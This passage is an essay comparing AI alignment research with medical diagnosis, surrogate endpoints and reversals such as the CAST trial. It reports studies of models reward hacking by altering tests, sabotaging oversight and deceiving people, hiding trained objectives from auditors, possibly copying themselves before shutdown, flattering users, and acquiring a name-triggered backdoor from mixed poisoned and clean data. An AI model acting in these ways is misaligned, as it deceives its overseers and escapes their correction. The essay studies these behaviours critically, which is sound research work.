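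The damage matters because researchers use model organisms to judge their tools, for instance in audits where teams search for a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such audit. One tool, the logit lens, translates a model's intermediate activity into words. It became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In 19 other model organisms, its success correlated with scores on a general knowledge test, with a coefficient of 0.76. A damaged model can therefore make a good tool look bad. Narrow training can also make a tool look better than it is, because it sometimes leaves obvious traces that make a fault too easy to find.

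Their remedy is to mix the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_altered

Raising q from 0 to 1 takes the fault from absent to full strength. At some value in between, the model may still have the fault but otherwise behave much as it did before. This deals with the unintended changes to the model's other behavior, but researchers still chose and introduced the fault.

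Faults that nobody implanted provide the best reply to the objection. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* cites two examples: OpenAI's o3-mini learned during training to alter a program's tests instead of fixing its bugs, and OpenAI had to withdraw a version of ChatGPT that was too eager to please. Such reward hacking is narrow, like writing insecure code, and the question is whether it spreads to other behavior in the same way.

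Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat in realistic training on programming tasks became misaligned more broadly. The experiments were not entirely natural, because the researchers gave the models a head start on cheating, either through the prompt or by first training them on artificial documents. Outsiders also cannot repeat the experiments exactly, because Anthropic has not published Claude's weights or the details of its training.

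Black and colleagues (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, came as close as they could with open models. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they used four models with 7 billion to 120 billion weights. All the training reliably produced cheating, but wider misalignment appeared only in some tests, such as whether a model would disrupt its own monitoring or frame a colleague, and it varied between models and runs. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions that had exposed the bad-advice models, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often than before the training, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

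So a narrow fault can probably spread into broader ones even without artificial data, though the spread seems weaker and less regular in more ordinary training. Effects in medicine often shrink in the same way between animals and patients. A researcher who tested a treatment only on the bad-advice models could easily misjudge how well it would work elsewhere.

At least one treatment that worked on a model organism has also worked elsewhere. Tan and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on models fine-tuned on bad examples, and it was also one of three measures that worked in Anthropic's reward-hacking experiments, along with preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training. But one success is little evidence of how often treatments carry over. Ineichen and colleagues could calculate their 5% rate only because they also counted the treatments that never advanced, and alignment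 researchers would have to keep a similar list of everything that has worked on a model organism.

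## Diagnosis: case descriptions, classification and the accuracy of tests

A researcher who deliberately builds a fault into a model organism knows what is wrong with it. When a commercial model misbehaves, somebody first has to notice the problem, describe it so that others can recognise it, and find out whether it is one condition or several. Doctors do this with case reports and disease classifications. They also measure how often their tests are wrong, which AI developers can rarely do yet.

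### What a case report can do

A case report describes one patient, or a few, in enough detail for another doctor to recognise the same condition. *A guide to writing case reports* gives two famous examples: James Parkinson's 1817 essay on the "shaking palsy", and a 1981 report of a rare cancer in a young man, the first description of what became known as AIDS. A doctor who saw one such patient could not have known that the disease was new without similar reports from other doctors.

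William Osler advised his colleagues to "always note and record the unusual", according to *The CARE (CAse REport) guidelines and the standardization of case reports*. Because doctors write up the patients who surprise them, case reports can't show how common a condition is. They also can't prove what caused the condition, as *The clinical case report* points out. Reports are also hard to compare if each author leaves out something different. The CARE guidelines, a 13-item checklist, are meant to make them more complete, according to *Tracing Data Journeys Through Medical Case Reports*.

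### Classifying by symptom or by cause

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Sydenham classified fevers by their timing. But Jeong (2026) notes in *M-CARE* that a fever that comes and goes can be caused by malaria, typhoid or an infection of the heart's lining. These need different treatments. A diagnosis is most useful when patients who share it respond to the same treatment, which is more likely if their illnesses have the same cause.

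Psychiatrists still classify mostly by symptoms because they don't know the causes of most mental disorders. In the 1970s researchers found that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than their British colleagues did. The American Psychiatric Association responded to such findings in 1980 with the third edition of its diagnostic manual, DSM-III, which gave explicit criteria for each disorder.

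Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 if they do no better than chance and 1 if they always agree.

Agreement between clinicians diagnosing schizophrenia, measured by kappa, was 0.57 in a 1970s analysis, 0.81 in the DSM-III trials and 0.46 in the DSM-5 (2013) trials. For major depression, the DSM-5 trials found a kappa of only 0.28, according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*. The trials had different designs, so some of the fall may reflect harder tests. Standards also fell, since researchers in the 1970s considered kappa satisfactory only above 0.7, while those who ran the DSM-5 trials called 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

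*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) removed one source of disagreement by giving doctors identical written cases. Each of 1,038 doctors in 19 countries read up to two of nine cases and chose diagnoses from a list of 30 disorders. Agreement was 0.48 on a statistic closely related to kappa that allows for many raters. Chance agreement was 13.1%, so two doctors agreed on about 0.131 + 0.48 × 0.869 = 55% of cases. Doctors with more experience did not agree significantly more often.

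The doctors' diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis in 94% of answers about the patient with bipolar disorder, but in only 37% to 54% for the three patients with schizophrenia. The reference diagnosis was a consensus among senior psychiatrists, since no blood test or scan could confirm it. Doctors can also agree and be wrong, as two followers of Galen might well have done when judging which patients had too much black bile.

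Psychiatrists agree more on a diagnosis when they all ask the same questions, as in a structured interview. *A pilot randomized trial comparing face-to-face and internet-based unified transdiagnostic treatment* cites kappas of 0.61 to 0.81 for one such interview. The trial's treatment is a single course of therapy for both anxiety and depression. Doctors also prescribe many of the same drugs for both, so the exact diagnosis often matters less for these patients than one might expect.

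### Two diagnostic schemes for AI

*A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) already proposed using psychiatry as a model for diagnosing AI systems. Psychiatrists identify disorders by deviance, distress, dysfunction and danger. Three of these criteria apply fairly easily to a language model, but nobody knows how to tell whether a model is in distress.

Kato and colleagues built a prototype catalogue of AI disorders, modelled on the DSM. It contains 45 disorders in nine chapters, each covering a function such as perception or memory. Every disorder has a code, diagnostic criteria and suggested treatments. The catalogue splits "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehoods, into several disorders with different causes. A model may state something false because its training data contained little about the subject, or because of the method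 used to pick its next word. More data might help in the first case but not in the second.

Kato and colleagues argue that AI can have diseases because it resembles the brain. They don't need this argument, since mechanics classify engine faults without comparing engines to brains. A more serious problem is that they drafted the catalogue with the help of language models and without a consensus of experts, using public reports that over-represent conspicuous failures in English. For some disorders they have not fully separated the symptoms from the diagnostic criteria, and they leave tests of agreement between raters to future work.

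Jeong's M-CARE adapts the CARE checklist into a report with 13 sections, one of which records the model's own account of its behaviour. He has published 20 cases in five categories, grouped mainly by the source of the problem, such as the model's training or its instructions. He also grades the evidence for each case. Only one case rests on a controlled experiment that his group repeated, and no other group has replicated any of the cases.

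Eight of the 20 cases come from a single agent, the one that rewrote its own file of rules, and rely on its own reports about itself. In one case, the agent received 312 instructions in 30 days, 76 of them ambiguous. It never asked its user what they meant and carried out only 54% of the ambiguous ones correctly. Jeong named the condition Clarification Aversion Syndrome and attributed it to training that rewards a model for seeming competent. He acknowledges that this and three other syndromes found in the same agent may be one condition.

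The treatment was a new instruction to ask for clarification, and the agent then reported no further rework. By Jeong's own rules, a fault in the weights calls for more training, and new instructions can at best relieve the symptoms, though relief may be all the user wanted. But anyone might give that instruction to an agent that never asks questions, so the diagnosis did little to help choose the treatment.

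Jeong takes some of his names for conditions, such as "delusion", from psychiatry, though he says he means them only as analogies. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), researchers claiming a literal match would have to show that something in the machine's history caused the change in it, rule out explanations that do not involve a process shared with people, and run an experiment for which rival theories of the condition in humans predict different results. Without such evidence, a psychiatric name gives no reason to expect that what helps patients will help models.

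### Scans without a normal range

A doctor can call a temperature of 40°C a fever because other doctors have measured many healthy people. Nobody has done the equivalent for AI models. Jeong faced this problem when he used his scanning tool, which offers five views of a model, including its weights, its activity and the route that information takes through it. He scanned three small models while they completed the sentence "The capital of France is". Activity was spread evenly across the layers of Google's Gemma but concentrated in the early layers of Meta's Llama. Without a healthy baseline, the scans can't show whether either pattern is abnormal.

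His solution is to compare a model with itself. He disabled or altered one component at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant:

| Model | Answer changed before training | Answer changed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 of 30 tests | 8 of 24 |
| Llama | 4 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen | 3 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

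Jeong thinks that a scan of the base model can predict whether such training will make it more fragile. In his explanation, Gemma had no working circuit for the answer and had to build a new, delicate one, whereas Llama only strengthened what it had. This is plausible, but he found the pattern after seeing the results, and he tested only three models on one sentence. Google, Meta and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) also trained their models differently, so the differences in fragility may come from the training rather than the base models. He could test his explanation by scanning new models and publishing his predictions before training them.

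Jeong has already withdrawn one diagnosis. He first attributed a disorder to Mistral, the model whose agents did badly as merchants in his simulated economy. He then decided that the simulation was more like a treadmill test, where an irregular heartbeat does not by itself mean heart disease.

### Agreement between raters, and whether the label helps

Nobody has tested whether independent raters would reach the same diagnosis with either scheme, but researchers have tested agreement on simpler classifications of AI failures. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), two people classified 150 failures from the software site GitHub and 80 from published papers, with kappas between 0.61 and 0.79. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people sorted 536 failures into four categories that could overlap. All three chose the same combination in 52% of cases. Agreement was lowest on whether an agent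 was repeating itself or had stalled (kappa 0.37).

These figures compare well with psychiatry, but the raters had fewer categories to choose from than the psychiatrists and mostly classified ordinary failures at work rather than hidden aims. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied conversations in which programmers objected to what a coding agent had done. Two experts agreed on the form of the problem in 79% of cases and on its cause in 65%. This suggests that classifying by cause is less reliable, but the evidence is mixed, since the raters in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* agreed best on the source of a failure.

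A label can be useful even if raters sometimes disagree, provided it helps them choose a treatment. Emergent misalignment is probably the best example so far. The treatment that Ustaomeroglu and Qu developed on a model trained to give bad financial advice also worked when the model was trained on other kinds of bad data. The different kinds of data therefore seem to produce much the same condition, at least in that small model.

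Most other labels lack such evidence. Researchers could get it with a randomised trial, assigning each of a few hundred failures either the treatment its diagnosis recommends or a standard one, such as more training on good examples. If both groups improved equally, the diagnoses would not be improving treatment.

### How to read a positive test

A diagnosis often depends on a test, which can miss a misaligned model or flag a sound one. The test's **sensitivity** is the share of misaligned models that it flags, and its **specificity** is the share of sound models that it passes. After a positive result, a developer wants to know how likely the flagged model is to be misaligned. This probability, the **positive predictive value**, depends on the test's sensitivity and specificity and on the **base rate**, the share of all models that are misaligned.

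Suppose that a test flags 90% of misaligned models and 1% of sound ones, and that one model in 1,000 is misaligned. Out of 100,000 models:

| | Misaligned | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models are misaligned, or about 8%. The test is wrong about few sound models, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the positives. With p for the base rate, the general formula is

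positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

If one model in ten were misaligned, the same test would have a predictive value of 91%.

Doctors deal with this by following a cheap screening test with a more accurate one. If a second test were only as accurate as the first but made its errors independently, it would flag 81 of the 90 misaligned models and about 10 of the 999 sound ones, raising the predictive value to 89%. Running the first test again would help much less, because a sound model that failed because it phrased things oddly would probably fail again for the same reason.

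The same arithmetic applies to conversations. Tang and colleagues had an AI model search 20,574 sessions for cases where an agent went against what the programmer asked for or wanted. The model flagged 29,896 cases. A second check, also by an AI model, rejected 46% of them, often because the programmer had never complained or because the evidence was missing from the log. Two experts then reviewed 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be genuine. Unless the second check rejected many genuine cases, only about half of those first flagged were genuine.

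### Why nobody knows the base rate

The figure of one in 1,000 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one. To find out how common a cancer is, doctors can confirm suspected cases by examining tissue under a microscope. Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that a model is misaligned, let alone that it is aligned. Any survey would count a model as healthy if it misbehaves only when nobody is checking, or if it can detect tests.

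They would also have to agree on what to count. Nearly every model sometimes does something its developer did not intend, so the base rate is close to 100% if any such behavior counts. It could be close to zero if the definition requires something stricter, such as pursuing a hidden aim across many situations.

Even with a perfect test and an agreed definition, researchers would have too few models to examine. If they tested 50 unrelated models and found nothing wrong, the true rate of faulty models could still be almost 6%, because at that rate they would find nothing about one time in 20. The leading models are also related, since each company reuses its data and methods, and the next model may be more capable than any in the sample. Researchers cannot estimate the rate from model organisms, because the people who make them decide how many are faulty.

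### Looking for a fault that someone has hidden

Model organisms can, however, help measure sensitivity, since researchers know the right answer. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without being told the objective, and three found it. This was encouraging, but with one model and four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 99%. The same people also could not repeat the test once they knew the answer.

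Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained half the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then trained all of them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

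The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that examine the model's internals generally helped less, though they sometimes made a large difference. For one model that was quietly hostile to AI regulation, the agent succeeded once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed the agent towards the subject.

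How the models were trained mattered as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, which had been trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. A developer who measured a tool's sensitivity only on the easiest group would greatly overestimate it for the hardest. Nobody knows which group a naturally misaligned model would resemble.

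The main results also include no healthy models, so they don't measure specificity. An agent that must always offer ten guesses would suggest ten faults even in a healthy model. One tool, which pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, often made models report faults they did not have, and the agent did worse with it. Adding healthy models to the benchmark and allowing the agent to answer "nothing found" would show how often it raises a false alarm.

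A clean result can also mislead. A treadmill test can't show how a patient's heart responds to exertion if the patient stands still. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in automated audits, in which an AI auditor gives models opportunities to weaken human control over them. In one scenario, a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models never tried, but the transcripts showed that they had not noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work, so the test did not show what they would have done if they had noticed.

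## Surrogate measures and treatments later found harmful

Audits and benchmarks measure how a model behaves in tests, but developers need to know how much harm it does in use. Medical researchers have the same problem when they rely on a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, such as cholesterol in place of heart attacks. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. In 1989, doctors learned that by relying on one of their most trusted surrogates, they had given many patients a drug that could kill them.

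### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's main pumping chambers. Most notice little or nothing. But survivors with many extra beats were more likely to die than those with few, even among patients whose hearts pumped equally well. Many of these deaths were sudden and came from a lethal heart rhythm, which an extra beat can set off, so it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives.

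The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, for patients with life-threatening or troublesome rhythms. Doctors also gave them to people whose extra beats were harmless in themselves. According to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), the manufacturers marketed both drugs vigorously and estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them.

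The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set out to test whether suppression saved lives. It began in 1982 with a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that drugs could suppress the beats but was too small to say anything about deaths. The full trial, known as CAST, started enrolling patients in 1987. The institute's own summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, describes how it worked:

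1. Doctors recorded each patient's heartbeat for at least 18 hours. Patients qualified if they had six or more extra beats an hour and a heart that pumped below a set strength.
2. Every patient who qualified then took one of the drugs openly. Patients stayed in the trial only if they tolerated it and their extra beats fell by at least 80%.
3. Chance decided who continued on the drug and who switched to a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

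Because of the second step, the trial compared only patients in whom the drugs had already succeeded on the surrogate measure, suppression of extra beats. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients met this condition. If suppressing extra beats saved lives, the benefit should have appeared in these patients.

In April 1989 the board that monitored the trial's safety looked at the interim results. To its surprise, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The organisers stopped that part of the trial within days. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals, after an average of ten months, as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. By cause, they were:

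| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one additional death for every 21 patients treated. A doctor with 20 such patients would have expected one death or none in ten months without the drugs, and one or two with them. That difference was too small for any one doctor to notice, but doctors could see on the recordings that the extra beats had gone.

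The organisers continued testing a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial, which they also stopped early. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010), more patients died on moricizine than without it in the first 14 days. Over the longer term, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first trial could not have revealed early deaths of this kind because every patient took a drug during the opening weeks, so there was no comparison group.

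### Why fewer extra beats did not mean fewer deaths

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) gives two conditions for a valid surrogate. It must correlate strongly with the outcome, and a treatment's effect on the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Extra heartbeats met the first condition to some extent, since patients who had more of them died more often, but they failed the second because a treatment's effect on them did not capture its whole effect on survival.

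One possible reason is that extra beats are partly a sign of damaged heart muscle, and a drug that suppresses them does not repair the damage. This could explain why the drugs did no good, but to kill people they must also have had an effect that the count of extra beats did not measure. The leading suggestion, described in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017), is that both drugs did this by slowing the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. When the signal is slow, the muscle ahead of it is more likely to have recovered by the time it arrives, so the signal can travel in a circle and keep re-exciting the heart. Poor blood supply and a build-up of the drug may have contributed.

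Lane and Tinker describe the same problem with d-sotalol, which acts on a different channel in heart cells. Researchers had to stop a trial of the drug in similar patients early; 5.0% of those taking it died, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure, had improved survival after heart attacks, and Maloney notes that they apparently did so without relying on suppressing extra beats.

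*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors then overgeneralised the CAST result. They stopped giving flecainide to people with many kinds of heart disease, according to the review, although the trial had included only heart attack survivors. A trial that discredits a treatment, like one that supports it, provides little evidence about patients unlike those who took part.

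### Hormone therapy: a reversal that doctors later revised

A **medical reversal** occurs when a better study shows that an established treatment does no good or does harm. The most disputed example is hormone therapy after menopause. Health records had seemed to support the therapy, and it also improved a surrogate measure by lowering cholesterol.

A trial in the Women's Health Initiative overturned it. Researchers randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to take either a placebo or oestrogen with a second hormone, progestin. They stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of about five years. For every 10,000 women who took the hormones for a year, there were about seven more heart attacks or coronary deaths than in the placebo group, eight more strokes, eight more clots in the lungs and eight more breast cancers. There were also six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures,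 and overall death rates were about equal. Millions of women stopped treatment after the results came out.

But the women in the trial were 63 on average, and most women who want hormones are in their late forties or fifties and want them for hot flushes. In 2007 the researchers pooled the trial with a companion trial of oestrogen alone and grouped the women by time since menopause. Heart disease was 24% less common on hormones than on placebo among women less than ten years past menopause, but 28% more common among those 20 or more years past it.

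Randomisation still protects such a comparison, because chance decided who took hormones within each group. But researchers can divide patients in many ways, and some divisions will show a pattern by luck. The 24% reduction was compatible with no effect, and when the researchers divided the women by age instead of time since menopause, the trend was weak enough to be due to chance. The reanalysis is fairly good evidence that hormones are less dangerous for younger women, but much weaker evidence that they protect the heart.

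In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the prominent warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the labels of these drugs. It kept a warning about womb cancer for products that contain only oestrogen. The agency relied mainly on reinterpreting existing studies, as no new trial of similar size had appeared.

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) still counts the 2002 hormone therapy result as a reversal, because the trial's researchers concluded in 2013 that women should not take hormones to prevent chronic disease. That conclusion has held up well, but many doctors also inferred from it that a woman of 51 with severe hot flushes should avoid hormones because they had harmed women of 70, and that inference has not.

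### Beta blockers after a heart attack

A treatment can also lose its benefit because the care around it improves. The trials that established beta blockers took place mostly before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries, and patients then were left with more damaged hearts. Three recent trials have tested whether today's patients still need the drugs if their hearts pump reasonably well:

| Trial | Patients | With beta blockers | Without |
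|---|---|---|---|
| REDUCE-AMI (2024) | 5,020 | 7.9% died or had another heart attack | 8.3% |
| REBOOT (2025) | 8,438 | 22.5 events per 1,000 patients a year | 21.7 |
| BETAMI–DANBLOCK (2025) | 5,574 | 14.2% had an event | 16.3% |

The first two trials found no benefit. The third found one, mainly because fewer patients on beta blockers had another heart attack. It counted more kinds of event than the others, and like REBOOT it admitted some patients whose hearts pumped slightly below normal. Researchers later combined the data from these and smaller trials. They found that patients with slightly weak hearts had about a quarter fewer events on the drugs, while those with normal pumping did no better. This accounts for much of the disagreement, though fewer than 2,000 of the patients had slightly weak hearts.

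Alignment interventions could go out of date in the same way, and faster. Additional training that prevented some fault in a 2024 model may not improve a 2026 model whose other training already prevents it, but could still cause the same side effects.

### How common are reversals?

*A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 1,344 that tested a medical practice. Of these, 363 tested a practice already in use. According to the trade publication HospiMedica, 146 of the 363 (40%) reversed the practice, 138 (38%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive. Advisory Board (2013), a healthcare research company, opened its account of the study by stating that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective.

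The study does not support that statement, because its 40% figure covers only practices that researchers chose to test and whose results a journal chose to publish. Researchers rarely spend years testing a practice that nobody doubts. No one is running a placebo-controlled trial of insulin for type 1 diabetes, for example, so insulin is not counted. A leading journal is also more likely to publish a trial that overturns common practice than one that confirms it.

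The choice of denominator makes a large difference as well. Herrera-Perez and colleagues searched three leading journals, including later years of the same one, and *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers cancer journals from 2009 to 2018:

| Survey | Reversals | Share of all studies of a practice | Share of studies of established practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 11% of 1,344 | 40% of 363 |
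| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 13% of 3,017 | 24% of 1,644 |
| Cancer journals | 64 | 4% of 1,542 | 13% of 495 |

Some of the reversals are doubtful. Herrera-Perez and colleagues looked for a systematic review of each of their 396 practices. Reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive on 109, and the other 78 had no review. The list includes breast cancer screening for women in their forties, based on a trial in which screened women had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. The margin of error ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the trial left open whether screening prevents these deaths. In 2024 an official American panel recommended mammograms every two years from the age of 40.

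Other entries have stronger evidence behind them. Guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10.0% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without them developed a clot. Problems such as damaged skin occurred in 5% of patients with stockings and 1% of those without. The surveys are useful as long lists of such cases from every branch of medicine, but they do not provide a failure rate that would apply to alignment.

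### Human feedback and flattery

Has any alignment intervention undergone a reversal, in which a better study finds an established treatment useless or harmful on balance? **Iatrogenic harm**, meaning harm that the treatment itself causes, is a weaker criterion, because even a useful treatment can cause it.

Flattery is the best-documented case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a high rating is a surrogate for a good answer, and the two usually go together. But people also like to hear that they are right, so a model can earn higher ratings by agreeing with them. Several research groups have found that such training can make models agree with users at the expense of accuracy, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much.

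As in CAST, the treatment improves the surrogate without improving the outcome, because flattery raises a model's ratings without helping the user. The drugs in CAST increased deaths, however, whereas nobody has shown that users would be better off with models that were never trained on human ratings. Flattery is therefore a side effect, comparable to the bleeding that aspirin causes. This would become a case of reversal if a randomised study found that people who used models trained on human ratings ended up worse informed, or worse off in some other important way, than people who used models trained by another method.

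### Safety instructions that backfired in Japanese

Fukui (2026, *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*) is a forensic psychiatrist who treats sex offenders and has seen many of them learn to talk fluently about remorse without changing how they act. He suspected that safety instructions might affect AI agents similarly.

In his simulations, ten agents spend a week in a residential facility. An authority figure pressures them into unwanted intimacy, punishes those who resist and finally orders them to be silent. Fukui gave none, some or all of the agents a short instruction, always in English, to refuse to take part in coercion and to protect vulnerable people. In the first experiment all agents ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. He ran each version 15 times in English and 15 times in Japanese, and scored the conversations by counting keywords and markers:

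pathology index = private thoughts + sexual content − protective speech

Each term in the index is measured in standard deviations. In English, the index fell from 1.27 when no agents had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did, while in Japanese it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Fukui's explanation is that about 89% of protective remarks in Japanese were appeals to group harmony, which sounded caring but did not defend anyone in particular.

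This looks like a treatment that helps one group of patients and harms another, but the evidence is weak. Fukui did not preregister a prediction for this experiment, and he did not expect the result. The Japanese increase would occur by chance about one time in 26. When he repeated the experiment with GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, the index fell in English for both, though Qwen's fall could have been due to chance, and neither model got worse in Japanese.

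The index is also a surrogate that nobody has validated. In a larger experiment by Fukui, the instruction lowered the index in eight of 16 languages. The difference between those eight and the rest came entirely from private thoughts, which the agents wrote in brackets or between asterisks, and not from sexual content or protective speech. An agent that privately objects to what is going on therefore counts as sicker than one that has no objection.

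His second measure, a "dissociation index", has a worse problem, because it can rise when an instruction works exactly as intended. The index adds private thoughts to protective speech and subtracts sexual content. If an instruction raises protective speech by one standard deviation, lowers sexual content by one, and leaves private thoughts unchanged, the index rises by two. Fukui reports increases in 15 of 16 languages as a nearly universal harm, but a successful instruction would produce them too.

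One of his findings is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on either index. He told agents in the Japanese simulations to address each other by name, hoping that they would stand up for individuals. The ratio of group words to individual words fell from 310 to 1 to 43 to 1, apparently a great improvement. But the agents had met the measurable target while changing little else. Appeals to harmony fell only from 89% to 86% of protective speech, because agents wrote things like "Yuki-san, let's all protect each other together".

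A companion paper, also called *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), argues that such harm is built into alignment, not just a side effect of it. Fukui's own English results count against this, since the instruction lowered the index in all three models. His Japanese result is best taken as an early warning and a reason for developers to test safety instructions in every language they sell in, which they can do cheaply.

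### Clean data that strengthened a hidden fault

The third case is inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model behaves well once the request is removed. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found a way it could go wrong.

In their simplest experiment, which was unrelated to safety, the researchers told a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users. The newly trained model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. It had acquired a **backdoor**, a behaviour that appears only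 in response to a particular trigger. Training on 20 times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

The explanation is a form of confounding. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training tends to attribute it to the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and ordinary conversations don't involve that task. The clean lists act as a comparison group. They contain the task without the name and without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe the strength of the backdoor with a simple formula:

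L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples:

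No clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 0.03

100,000 closely matching clean examples: L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 0.76

The formula gets the general shape right. It does not explain why another small model, Gemma, learned the backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

In the safety version, the poisoned examples paired an inoculation prompt with a model gaming the way its work was scored. The clean examples paired an ordinary prompt with ordinary answers. After training only on the poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the inoculation prompt was present, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four out of five examples were clean, the rate rose to 15.7%. With a similar prompt that the model had never seen, it was 9.5%. With the ordinary prompt, the rate stayed near the untrained model's, so the inoculation still worked in normal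 use.

These results come from small models, mostly trained with a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, and from data that the researchers built for the purpose. The misalignment figures come from the worst point in each training run. The results are an early warning about inoculation prompting, though they do not overturn it. They are also an early warning about a common way of checking data. A developer who tests a batch of examples by training on that batch alone may find it harmless, then create a backdoor by mixing it with clean data. The effect depends on the type of clean data, since mathematics problems did not strengthen this backdoor and general instructions strengthened it only slightly.

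None of the three cases is a true reversal, but this is only weak evidence that alignment treatments are sound. Doctors discovered that encainide was killing people only because someone paid for a large trial to measure deaths after the drug was already in wide use. Nobody has yet run a comparable trial to measure whether a standard alignment treatment harms users.

### Refusal rates and benchmarks as surrogates

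Developers usually judge an alignment intervention by a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. A common score is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The refusal rate is a surrogate for the outcome of interest, which is harm in the world. It can rise while harm stays the same, for instance if the model learns to refuse only requests worded like those in the benchmark, or if the requests it newly refuses would not have caused harm.

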